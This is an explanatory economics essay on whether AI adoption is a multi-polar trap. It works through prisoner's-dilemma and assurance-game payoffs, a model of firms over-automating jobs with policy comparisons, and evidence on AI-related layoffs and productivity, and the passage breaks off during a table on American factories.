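# Multi-polar traps in AI adoption: whether those who hold back are outcompeted

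## What a multi-polar trap is, and why complex AI might favour early adopters

A multi-polar trap is a situation in which competition pushes independent rivals into a choice that all of them would prefer nobody made. Common examples are arms races, overfishing and doping in sport. A country that disarms alone may invite an attack, a skipper who limits his catch leaves more fish for other boats, and a clean cyclist loses to a doped one. This can happen even when nobody involved is greedy or stupid. "Multi-polar" means that no single power can decide for everyone.

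Many people now describe the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) as a multi-polar trap. A firm buys an AI system because its competitors have one, parents pay for one because other children have it, and a developer that slows down fears losing to one that does not. Whether the description fits may differ from one field to another. It depends on how much an adopter (an actor who uses an AI system for a given purpose) gains over an abstainer (one who could use it but does not), how long the gain lasts, and whether the rivals could agree to hold back. AI's complexity might also make the pressure to adopt worse than usual, and much of the case for worrying rests on that possibility.

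### The trap in numbers

Suppose two translation agencies, North and South, each make a profit of 10 a year. Each could let an AI system write its first drafts. An agency that does so takes customers worth 4 from the other, because it delivers faster and charges less, and it bears costs of 2 for fees, corrections and translators who slowly get out of practice. The possible outcomes are these:

| | South abstains | South adopts |
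|---|---|---|
| North abstains | North 10, South 10 | North 6, South 12 |
| North adopts | North 12, South 6 | North 8, South 8 |

North's reasoning is short. If South abstains, adopting brings North 12 and abstaining 10. If South adopts, adopting brings 8 and abstaining 6. Adopting is therefore North's dominant strategy, the choice that pays best whatever the other does, and South's position is identical. So both adopt, and both finish with 8 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the dominant strategies of all players lead to a result that is worse for all than joint restraint. The 4 that each agency takes from the other is an externality: a cost that falls on someone else and so does not enter the chooser's own reckoning. (Customers get cheaper translations out of all this. A trap for the rivals can be a fine thing for everyone else,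 which is one reason competition law forbids many agreements among rivals to hold back.)

The same arithmetic applies to 101 agencies. Each adopter still gains 4 in customers and pays 2, but the 4 now comes from a hundred rivals, at 0.04 each. An agency with *k* adopting rivals earns 10 − 0.04*k* if it abstains and 12 − 0.04*k* if it adopts, so adopting earns it 2 more whatever the value of *k*. Once every agency has adopted, *k* is 100 and each earns 8, as before. But holding back alone now has a different effect. An agency that abstains gives up 2 and saves each rival only 0.04, which is too little for any of them to notice or repay.

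For AI adoption to be a trap of this kind, three things have to be true:

- Adopting pays each actor, whatever the others do.
- Adoption by others hurts those who abstain.
- All of them would prefer joint restraint to joint adoption.

The preference for joint restraint is the easiest of these to take for granted. Suppose the AI system also brings each agency new business worth 3 that nobody had before. If both adopt, each now earns 11 instead of the original 10. An agency that abstains alone still drops to 6, as in the table, but there is no trap because both agencies are better off when both adopt. Showing that a trap exists therefore requires some evidence about what adoption costs and what it creates, as well as evidence that adopters pull ahead of abstainers.

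*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) examines why rising productivity has not shortened the working week as Keynes expected, and why AI development does not slow down despite the warnings. It looks for five conditions in both cases: (1) there are several independent decision-makers; (2) each has two options, and the aggressive one harms the others; (3) the aggressive option is better for each player whatever the others do; (4) every player prefers universal restraint to universal aggression; and (5) restraint is hard to enforce, for example because there is no authority or because it is difficult to see what rivals do. Dasdan proves, with a computer check of the proof, that conditions 3 and 4 are enough by themselves to make universal aggression the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Everyone is worse off in that equilibrium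 than under universal restraint.

That proof doesn't need a separate assumption that abstainers are harmed. In the table, joint restraint (10) beats joint adoption (8), which beats abstaining alone (6), so a lone abstainer must be worse off than under joint restraint. Harm to abstainers is still worth checking separately, because it can occur even without a shared preference for restraint, as in the case of the extra 3.

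In earlier versions of the paper, Dasdan made the stronger claim that the trap arises only where the aggressive choice is dominant for every player. The 2026 version keeps this claim for identical players but withdraws it for unequal ones, using a small counterexample. One player always does better by defecting. The other would rather cooperate with a cooperator, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but against a certain defector it defects too, for 1 instead of 0. Both finish with 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating. One determined adopter may therefore be enough to pull in a rival who would have preferred to hold back. Dasdan states the condition about enforcement only informally, and treats the persistence of such traps as a hypothesis. The paper also includes a "Tragedy Index", on which the governance of transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons, but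 the scores are Dasdan's own gradings and it is hard to put much weight on them.

### Games that need different remedies

The incentives change if an agency that adopts alone earns 9 instead of 12, perhaps because customers resent machine drafts and can still get human ones from the other agency. With the other payoffs unchanged, North now does better to abstain if South abstains (10 against 9) and to adopt if South adopts (8 against 6). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if confident that the others will. It has two stable outcomes. Either both agencies abstain, or both adopt and earn less. They can end up in the worse outcome just because each fears that the other will adopt.

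If North puts the chance that South will abstain at *p*, then abstaining is worth 6 + 4*p* on average and adopting is worth 8 + *p*, so North should abstain once *p* exceeds two-thirds. North needs only a credible promise from South, which raises *p*. Bank runs have the same structure. Depositors withdraw because they expect others to withdraw, and deposit insurance stops the run by guaranteeing their money, up to the insured limit, whatever other depositors do.

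In the prisoner's dilemma the same promise is useless, because if North is certain that South will abstain, it can make 12 by adopting instead of 10 by abstaining. A binding agreement would help if the parties could detect a breach and punish it with a penalty larger than the 2 gained by breaching. Whether a promise is enough therefore depends on which game people are in, and outsiders often cannot tell. Robert Jervis, a political scientist whose work Dasdan draws on, analysed arms races as both games, since some states arm whatever their neighbours do and others arm only because they expect their neighbours to.

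Rivals also meet more than once, which gives them a way to punish without a court. In the simplest arrangement everyone holds back until a breach comes to light, and from then on everyone defects for good. Dasdan gives the exact condition under which this holds together:

(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*

Here *G* is the gain from a single breach, *v* is how much more cooperation is worth per period than universal defection, ψ is the chance that a breach is detected, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to this one. For the two agencies in the first table, *G* and *v* are both 2. If every breach is detected, the arrangement survives as long as δ is at least one-half. If only one breach in ten is detected, δ must be at least 0.91, so the agencies must be very patient. Breaches involving AI may be hard to detect, because a finished translation, essay or piece of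 code may carry little trace of how its author produced it. Nobody has good figures for δ or ψ in the cases people care about, and Dasdan does not measure them.

Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) reports on thousands of games that student volunteers played for real money at the University of Michigan. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, players tended to lock into either steady cooperation or steady conflict, and the first few rounds seemed to decide which. Once conflict had set in, hardly anyone managed to keep cooperating with an opponent who was making money at their expense.

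A positional race is a competition for rank, in which one actor's gain is another's loss and equal effort by all cancels out. The agencies' first table already includes this element, since customers only move between agencies. An entrance examination with a fixed number of places is a purer case. If every candidate improves by ten marks, the same candidates get in. The group gains nothing from the improvement itself, so if taking part requires any effort or money, the candidates would be better off if they all held back.

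Such races also have no obvious stopping point. Platt illustrates this with the economist Martin Shubik's party game, in which a host auctions a dollar in five-cent steps. The two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. Somebody who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only five cents if the rival gives up. If they bid, the rival faces the same choice. In a trial with play money, bidding reached $4 before the players tired of it. In races for rank, however, an equal cut in everyone's effort leaves the order unchanged, so a cap on effort is enough and nobody has to abstain altogether.

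### Olson, Platt and Alexander

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account of the many-player version. Olson argued that large groups fail to provide themselves with things that would benefit every member, because each member can enjoy the benefit without contributing. Small groups manage better, since each member's share of the benefit is larger and it is easier to notice who isn't contributing.

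Platt explained the trap through the psychology of reward. A social trap, like a fish trap, is easy to enter and hard to back out of. People are drawn in because the reward is immediate and the cost comes later, or because the reward is private and the group bears the cost. Platt was blunt that one or two volunteers do not save an overgrazed common by unilateral restraint, that is, by keeping their cows off it without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Saving it takes an authority that issues tickets and sets bag limits, as fish and game commissions do, often with the support of the hunters themselves. Platt also suspected that such an authority might be easier to create among many competitors than among two or three, because a crowd can overrule one powerful holdout. This seems to conflict with Olson, but both may be right about different stages, since members of a small group can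 watch each other more easily and a large group can more easily impose a rule on its strongest member.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) popularised the phrase "multipolar trap" and gave fourteen examples, from farming to scientific publishing. In such a trap, people compete for one thing, and someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else that people value. The others do the same or fall behind. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and deliberate coordination all slow this process, but he feared that new technology would erode most of these restraints. The gloomier parts of the essay depend on competition being so fierce that it leaves no room for waste, and most firms, schools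 and laboratories have more slack than that.

### Why complexity might favour those who start early

Here, a system is complex if it has so many interacting parts that nobody can work out its behaviour by inspecting it. The argument that complex AI rewards early adopters depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

Complex AI might favour early adopters because it can handle tasks that simple rules cannot. Programmers can write down the rules for payroll, but nobody has managed to write adequate rules for translating a contract. The systems that translate well learned from examples, and they contain billions of adjustable numbers whose combined effect no one can work out by inspecting them. If such tasks require this complexity, then people who accept a system they cannot fully understand will perform better today than those who insist on simple rules. This conclusion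 seems fairly safe for those tasks, but many others are like payroll, where a complex system only adds new ways to go wrong.

The next claim is that using such a system well takes experience that rivals cannot copy from outside. The best support for this comes from research on business strategy that predates modern AI. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) asked why some winning strategies stay unmatched even though anyone can study them. Rivkin's model leaves out patents, scarce resources and threats against imitators, so any remaining protection must come from complexity.

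These models describe a firm as a list of *N* yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to organise work in teams or whether to pay by results. Each decision's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* others. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, takes a firm's performance to be the average of these contributions. If *K* is zero, a firm can settle its decisions one at a time, and twenty decisions need about twenty trials. If the decisions interact, the firm can't settle them separately and has to search among combinations, of which twenty decisions allow 1,048,576. Rivkin shows that finding the best combination is computationally intractable, meaning that no known method avoids a search that grows extremely fast as decisions are added.

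Firms fall back on trial and error, but interactions between decisions make that unreliable too. Suppose a translation agency is deciding whether to use AI drafts and whether to reorganise its translators as checkers. It earns 5 if it does neither, 3 with AI drafts but no checkers, 4 with checkers who have little to check, and 9 with both. If it tries one change at a time, its earnings fall either way, so it goes back to 5 and stays there. Rivkin calls such a position a local peak, and with many decisions there are many of these peaks, most of them low.

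Copying a successful rival is a difficult way round this because, Rivkin finds, small errors carry large penalties. As an illustration, a copier with a 90% chance of getting each of twenty decisions right has about a 12% chance of getting them all right. One mistake spoils one of the twenty decisions' contributions if the decisions don't interact, but about ten if each contribution also depends on nine other decisions. A rival can therefore adopt many of the critical ingredients and still fall well short, which is how Rivkin explains why some strategies keep earning superior returns after competitors have copied much of them.

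More complexity does not always give the leader more protection, though. In a follow-up, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), Rivkin compared a rival's attempt to imitate a firm's success with the firm's own attempt to repeat it elsewhere. Both are easy when the strategy is simple and equally hard when it is very intricate. The original firm has an advantage only at moderate complexity, and only if it knows more than the rival about why the strategy worked. An early adopter of AI that does not understand why it succeeded in one office may not be able to repeat that success in the next.

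A larger problem with applying this research to AI is that Rivkin's model is about complexity in how a firm's decisions depend on each other, while the complexity of an AI system is in the product. A firm can use a very complex system for a simple task, such as correcting the grammar in its letters, and any competitor could do the same within a week. Rivkin's result therefore applies to AI only if getting real value out of it means rearranging many connected decisions about staffing, checking, pricing and data. Otherwise, competitors can easily copy what early adopters do with it.

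The last claim is that the complexity that helps today also hides problems until later. The most likely problems are errors that nobody can trace, dependence on a supplier, and skills that fade from lack of practice. Platt gives a general reason to expect people to underestimate them. Quick results shape behaviour far more than slow ones, partly because people can't tell which of many earlier acts caused a late consequence. This reasoning is about how people respond to rewards, so it doesn't establish how large AI's hidden problems are in any particular trade.

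Hidden costs also change the kind of problem the agencies face. If adopting in the first table really costs 5, of which only 2 shows in the first years, a lone adopter earns 9 and two adopters earn 5 each, so abstaining is the better choice whatever the other agency does. North and South would both hold back without an agreement if they knew the full cost. They believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but they are actually underestimating the cost of adopting, so they need better information rather than a treaty.

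### Slow to adopt, easy to buy

Two objections cut against the idea that early adopters gain a lasting lead, and they pull in opposite directions.

Complexity hinders adopters too. The interactions that make a system hard to copy also make it slow and expensive to fit into an existing organisation, and productivity may even fall at first. Rivkin uses the same model to explain why some bundles of good practice spread slowly although they improve performance. If adoption takes years and the early results are poor, an organisation that holds back has time to watch, and is under less pressure to follow at once than it seems.

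The other objection is that vendors sell the same model to everyone. *The Dual Role of Modularity* (Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy, 2008) simulated firms whose decisions fall into self-contained modules, alongside firms whose decisions connect more widely. The firms innovated, and then the weak performers copied the strong. The modular firms innovated well, but imitators eroded their gains. Leaders kept their advantage when there were even a few connections between modules. The study was prompted by IBM, whose dominance in computer hardware began to decline at about the time it adopted a modular design that other manufacturers could build devices for. A chatbot subscription is about as modular as a purchase can be. By analogy, any advantage from the subscription alone should be brief, but an advantage that comes from rebuilding the firm around it could last.

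Know-how also spreads through consultants, online guides and open-source tools. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated firms that could either copy one successful neighbour or draw on a catalogue of practices common among many high performers. Firms that took items from the catalogue without checking whether they fitted never outperformed firms that copied a neighbour. Firms that first compared several candidates with their own arrangements did better than both, by a margin that grew with the number of interactions, and most of the benefit came from looking at about eight candidates. Almirall and Tucci offer generative AI as an illustration but say their model does not represent the AI industry. The results are therefore at most a hint that equal access to the same system would narrow the gap between early and late adopters without closing it, because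 the gains went to firms that could judge what fitted. A simulation cannot show whether the lead would last months or decades.

### Losing ground and going out of business

An outcompeted firm may earn less or may close. In the first table, the lone abstainer's profit falls from 10 to 6, but the agency stays in business. For it to close, the loss would have to be large and persistent. If the adopter took customers worth 12 instead of 4, the abstainer would lose 2 a year, and savings of 10 would keep it open for five years. It might still come out ahead if the adopter's hidden costs arrived in the third year, but if they arrived in the eighth, it would already have closed despite being right about AI.

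Those who abstain can also adopt later, at a lower price, and learn from the early adopters' mistakes. How much the delay harms them depends on whether they can regain what they lost by waiting. A company that loses a customer can usually bid for the work again the next year, but a pupil who misses a university place by two marks can rarely retake the exam on the same terms.

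## Companies replacing workers: a model in which every firm automates too much

The two translation agencies harmed each other by taking customers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can also harm its rivals less directly, because workers who lose their jobs have less to spend on the rivals' products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, firms replace more workers than is good even for their own profits, although they all foresee the result. The formulas below come from the paper's first version, published in March 2026.

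### How the model works

Imagine a sector in which *N* firms make the same product. Each has a fixed amount of work, divided into tasks, and at first people do all of it for a wage of *w* per task. Then an AI system arrives that can do any task at a cost of *c*, which is less than *w*. Each task that a firm automates costs one worker a job and saves the firm

*s* = *w* − *c*

Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and the model represents this with a friction parameter, *k*. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting the AI system to the next one costs *k*α. If *k* is 1, that cost is 0.1 when the firm has automated 10% of its tasks and 0.6 when it has automated 60%.

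A displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage, through a new job, benefits or some other source, and loses the rest. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's product. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

from the sector's sales. In the basic version, the owners of the firms spend nothing on the product themselves.

Because the goods are identical and sell at one price, the firms share the sector's sales, and any fall in them, equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest as an externality.

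Each firm's choice follows directly. One more automated task brings in *s*, loses ℓ/*N* in sales and costs *k*α in friction, so the firm carries on until these balance, at

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop earlier, at

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

The gap between the two is

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

(A result below 0 means no automation, and a result above 1 means full automation.) The gap widens as the number of firms grows, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist bears all of it and so has no gap. In this model, competition pushes firms away from what is good for everyone, the opposite of what economists usually expect.

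### Seven firms

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1 and AI does a task for 0.3. Workers spend half their income in the sector, displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and *k* is 1. Then *s* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. A firm bears a seventh of ℓ, or 0.05, for each task it automates. Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks, but the best rate for all seven together is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%.

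To find a firm's profit compared with a world without automation, take its savings, *s*α, and subtract its friction costs, *k*α²/2, and its share of the sector's lost sales, which is ℓ times the average rate of automation. If everyone automates 65%, a firm saves 0.455 for each task in its original workload, spends 0.211 on friction and loses 0.228 in sales. It comes out 0.016 ahead. The other cases work the same way:

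| What the firms do | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|
| All seven automate 35% | +0.061 |
| All seven automate 65% | +0.016 |
| One automates 65%, the others 35% | +0.106 for the one |
| One abstains, the others automate 65% | −0.195 for the abstainer |

The firm that doesn't automate does badly because the other six have shrunk its market too, and it has no savings from automation to offset the loss. It is outcompeted because the sector's customers have less money, not because rivals have lured them away with faster or cheaper work, which was the threat the agencies faced.

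The firms in this example are still slightly better off than if AI had never arrived, but they lose about three-quarters of the gain they could have had by racing to automate. Workers lose far more. Their income per task falls from 1 to 0.755 if the firms stop at 35% automation, and to 0.545 if they go on to 65%.

The firms' small gain can also disappear or become a loss. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70%, twice the joint optimum, and the gain would be zero. With seven firms and AI costing 0.5 per task instead of 0.3, each would automate 45% and finish 0.034 below where it started. AI that is only moderately cheaper than people can therefore leave firms worse off than very cheap AI, because each automated task saves less but loses the same amount of sales.

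### Why talking does not help, and what might

Other firms' automation lowers a firm's profit by an amount the firm can't influence, so it doesn't change what the firm gains from automating one more of its own tasks. Whatever its rivals do, the firm makes the most profit by automating 65% of its tasks. This makes 65% a dominant strategy, so a promise from rivals to hold back gives the firm no reason to automate less. If all seven firms agreed to stop at 35% and six complied, the seventh would make a profit of 0.106 by automating 65%, compared with 0.061 by complying.

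Without friction (*k* = 0), the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if automating a task saves less than the sales it destroys. If AI costs 0.8, for example, the saving *s* is 0.2, and a firm that automates alone gains 0.15 per task. If all seven firms automate fully, each loses 0.15 per task, but a firm that abstained alone would lose 0.30. If AI costs 0.3 instead, full automation is the best outcome for the firms jointly, so there is no trap.

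An enforceable agreement among some firms would reduce automation somewhat. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a group of *M* firms acting as one would choose an automation rate of (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If four of the seven firms joined, they would automate 50%, and each would make 0.028 instead of 0.016. But the three outsiders would still automate 65% and make 0.046 each, so every member would rather be an outsider.

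The model assumes that firms choose how much to automate only once. Real firms choose repeatedly, so Dasdan's condition for cooperation in repeated games can be applied here. In the example, a firm gains 0.045 per task from a breach, and each firm loses 0.045 per period once cooperation has collapsed. The gain and loss are equal for any number of firms, as long as the formulas above give rates between 0 and 1. As with the two agencies, the threat of a return to 65% sustains the agreement if the firms are moderately patient and every breach is detected, but they must be very patient if most breaches go unnoticed.

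Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated interaction would stop firms from automating too much. They argue that rivals cannot observe how much a firm has automated, that breaches are harder to detect and punish when there are many firms, and that automation is hard to reverse, so punishment cannot undo it. The first two reasons seem strong. The third is weaker, because the other firms would punish a breach by automating too, and this would still hurt the first firm even if it could not reverse its own automation.

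### Better AI

In the model, more productive AI widens the gap between the automation rate each firm chooses and the rate that is best for all firms jointly, but cheaper AI does not. If AI gets cheaper, *s* rises by the same amount in each firm's choice and in the joint optimum, so firms automate more but the gap stays the same.

If an AI system also produces more per task than a person, firms have another reason to automate, because a firm that does so ahead of its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of the sector's revenue. But every firm has the same reason, so they all expand together and their shares end up unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. In the terms used earlier, it adds a positional race to the externality.

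The effect can be large. Suppose AI produces 10% more per task than a worker, each firm's payroll is 1 before automation, and customers from outside the sector spend 10 in total. Each of the seven firms would then automate about 78% of its tasks instead of 65%, while the joint optimum would stay at 35%. The gain of 0.016 would turn into a loss of about 0.032, so the improvement in the technology would make every firm that uses it poorer. Customers would get more goods for their money, however, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not claiming that more productive AI lowers welfare overall.

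### Six policies

The paper evaluates six remedies by whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The table below applies the paper's formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Firms automate | Best for all firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
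| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Agreement among four firms | 50% (members only) | 35% | 15 points |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | none |

A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, raises spending by the same amount whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Neither policy changes the number of layoffs, though a basic income would make them easier to live through.

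Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little because they spend part of it in the sector. No firm would do this voluntarily, since it would give up all the profit it shared and get back only a small fraction of the extra sales. Severance pay works much like retraining, by replacing some of the lost income. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers cannot eliminate the excess automation unless it replaces all of that income, because much of the damage falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the bargaining.

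The firms in the table automate slightly more after retraining. The gap still narrows because displaced workers keep more of their spending power, which makes a higher rate of automation harmless to the other firms.

The tax on automation is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. Its rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost sales that falls on a firm's rivals. In the example, the rate is 0.30 per automated task, and a firm that pays it automates 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 35% of its tasks. If AI is also more productive than people, the rate has to be higher to cancel the race for market share. Governments would have to measure automation inside firms. Rivals cannot do this, but tax inspectors with access to payrolls and purchasing records perhaps could. If only one country imposed the tax, firms might also move the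 work abroad.

The firms might still oppose such a tax. At 35% automation, each would pay 0.105 per task and end up 0.044 below its starting point, unless the government gave the money back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on displaced workers. If those workers spent half of it in the sector and automation stayed at 35%, the firms would end up about 0.009 above their starting point, less than the 0.016 they gain without the tax. So whether correcting the trap benefits owners as well as workers depends on who gets the revenue.

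The March abstract also included the claim that *only* such a tax could correct the problem, which was too strong even by the paper's own formulas. Any policy that replaced all of workers' lost income would bring η to 1 and close the gap. The version of the abstract that Ganz (2026) quoted in August, in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, no longer contained the word "only", and a November revision softened "cannot" to "need not".

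### What the result depends on

The published responses to the paper mostly accept its central mechanism. Ganz reads it as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. On this reading, competition forces each firm to do what is rational for its own survival, and together the firms undermine the conditions they all depend on. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, supports the tax but rejects the paper's conclusion about basic income. Santens would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. The disagreement over basic income may be smaller than it looks, because the paper's negative result concerns a payment that goes to everybody alike. The paper distinguishes this from payments to people who have lost their jobs, which raise η.

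The more serious doubts are about the assumptions. The example assumes workers spend half their income on one sector, but hardly any real sector takes that much. A call-centre company's former staff buy almost nothing from call-centre companies. With λ at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the seven firms would automate 69.5%, three points above the joint optimum of 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is right, but the trap then includes every employer in the economy, which is far too many to make a pact. An agreement within one industry would mostly benefit firms in others.

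The result is even more sensitive to η. If displaced workers recover 90% of their income, the gap in the example falls from 30 points to about four. At η = 1 it disappears, and above 1 it reverses. Displaced workers would then move into better-paid jobs and spend more, but each firm would receive only a seventh of the resulting sales, so firms would automate too little. At η = 1.2, they would automate 71% when 80% would be best for all of them, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. The paper expects η to stay below 1, citing research that found large and lasting falls in earnings among workers displaced in earlier waves of job losses. It also acknowledges that η can rise over time as people retrain and new occupations appear.

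Wages can also adjust. When displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, pay falls, so replacing people with AI saves less. In the model, this reduces the excess automation but eliminates it only if wages fall almost to the cost of AI, which would stop the layoffs but leave everyone who still had a job poor.

A common objection to stories of this kind is that whoever receives the money saved on wages will spend or invest it. A commentator named MacDonell, in remarks carried by Finviz, made this argument against a Citrini Research essay that told a similar story of AI destroying its own customers. The accounts in the example partly support the objection. For each automated task, workers lose 0.7 of income, the employer saves 0.7 before friction, and the AI supplier receives 0.3. Demand falls in the model because it assumes that owners and suppliers spend none of this money in the sector.

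Relaxing that assumption for owners changes less than one might expect. If they spent half their profits in the sector, the gap would narrow from 30 points to 26. The reason is friction. The last few tasks that a firm automates save it almost nothing once it has paid for the integration, so they leave the owners with hardly any extra profit to spend. The workers who did those tasks cut their spending just as much as the first ones to go. (The money spent on integration is also somebody's income, perhaps a consultant's, and the model leaves that out.)

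Falling prices also count against the claim that nearly everyone loses. In the basic model, firms produce a fixed amount and sell all of it, so prices fall when spending falls. Owners and displaced workers have less money, but anyone whose income has not changed can buy the same goods for less. The paper's measure of the loss leaves out this gain because it adds up profits and wages in money terms.

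The model has no central bank, but central banks try to prevent spending from falling across a whole economy. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) start from the same worry that AI may cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. They find that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom, though in the short run AI makes the choice between inflation and employment harder. If a central bank reliably replaced the spending that automation removed, ℓ would in effect be zero and the firms would have no gap to close. But it could not do this for one sector at a time, and the new spending would not necessarily go to the people who lost their jobs.

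Real firms also differ in size. If the same reasoning applies to them, a firm with 40% of the sector's sales would bear 0.14 of the 0.35 and stop automating at 56%, while one with 2% would continue to 69%. The paper therefore predicts the worst over-automation in fragmented industries with very capable AI, not among the dominant technology companies.

Workers may also slow automation. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model a firm that needs its employees to teach an AI system their jobs. The employees can obstruct the training while still doing their work, for example by leaving out context the system needs. Firms that pay only wages may then automate more slowly, and adopt AI less often, than would be efficient. In April 2026, Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes and screens to train its AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against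 it, and by June the company had scaled the programme back. The layoff trap may still hold, but its model omits worker resistance, and nobody has shown whether that resistance is stronger than the pressure to automate.

### Layoffs so far

In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the case to introduce their argument.

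The job cuts attributed to AI since then are modest compared with ordinary layoffs, which exceed a million a month in the United States. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American job cuts that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, an average of about 5,000 a month. Only about 1,200 came in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Goldman finds the job losses concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and young technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than the technology industry as a whole. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

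Such counts can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may shrink by not replacing people who leave, which produces no layoffs to count. Wilkins also warns against attributing the cuts to automation alone, because evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive is still scarce.

Goldman sets the layoffs against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These jobs matter for the model because they bring in new spending, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the data-centre boom as one way η could rise above 1. But few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians, and the construction jobs will end once the data centres are finished.

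What happens to people who lose their jobs provides more direct evidence on η. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman sees signs of lasting harm, with workers aged 35 and over worst affected, and that finding a job now takes about five weeks longer. Five weeks without pay is about a tenth of a year's wages, so the extra delay alone would lower η only a little. A permanent drop in pay would lower it much more. The evidence so far suggests that η is below 1, as the trap requires, but it doesn't establish whether η is closer to 0.3 or 0.9, and the size of the gap depends mostly on that.

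The labor market may not stay calm. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically held off automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In November, Goldman described the expected wave of layoffs as delayed and forecast another year of little hiring and little firing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The model would be hard to test in a recession, because spending and employment would both be falling for other reasons.

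Layoffs alone could not confirm the trap, since firms also cut staff when automation is simply profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a better sign would be profits shrinking across an industry while its firms replace workers on a large scale. They propose looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, but accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to show.

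## Companies that adopted AI: did they pull ahead of those that did not?

The layoff model assumes that AI saves a firm money almost immediately. If that is right, companies that use AI should already be ahead of those that don't, and in Europe they are. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied surveys of European firms from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI sold about 16% more per employee than non-users of similar size and age in the same country and industry.

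Most of that gap probably has nothing to do with AI. Large, profitable and well-managed companies tend to adopt first, and they would have outsold the others anyway. Economists call this selection. Once Aldasoro and colleagues adjusted for differences in assets, profits, debt and investment, the gap shrank to about 3%. Any claim that adopters pull ahead depends on how well the researchers accounted for selection.

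### Early losses in American factories

The most detailed study of the period soon after adoption found losses. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on two datasets, one covering about 28,500 factories in 2021 and the other following about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The AI they studied is older than ChatGPT: cameras that spot defects, guided vehicles, and software that schedules production or predicts when a machine will break down. About 23% of American factories used some AI in 2021.

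At first sight the factories that used more AI did better, producing about 10% more value for each standard deviation of AI use (roughly, the typical distance between a factory and the average). Allowing for size and industry removed the advantage. McElheran and colleagues then estimated the effect on productivity, meaning output from given staff and equipment, in three ways:

| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
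|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, allowing for size, industry, management, age and equipment | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Factories that used more AI because they did not lack expertise | 44% lower |

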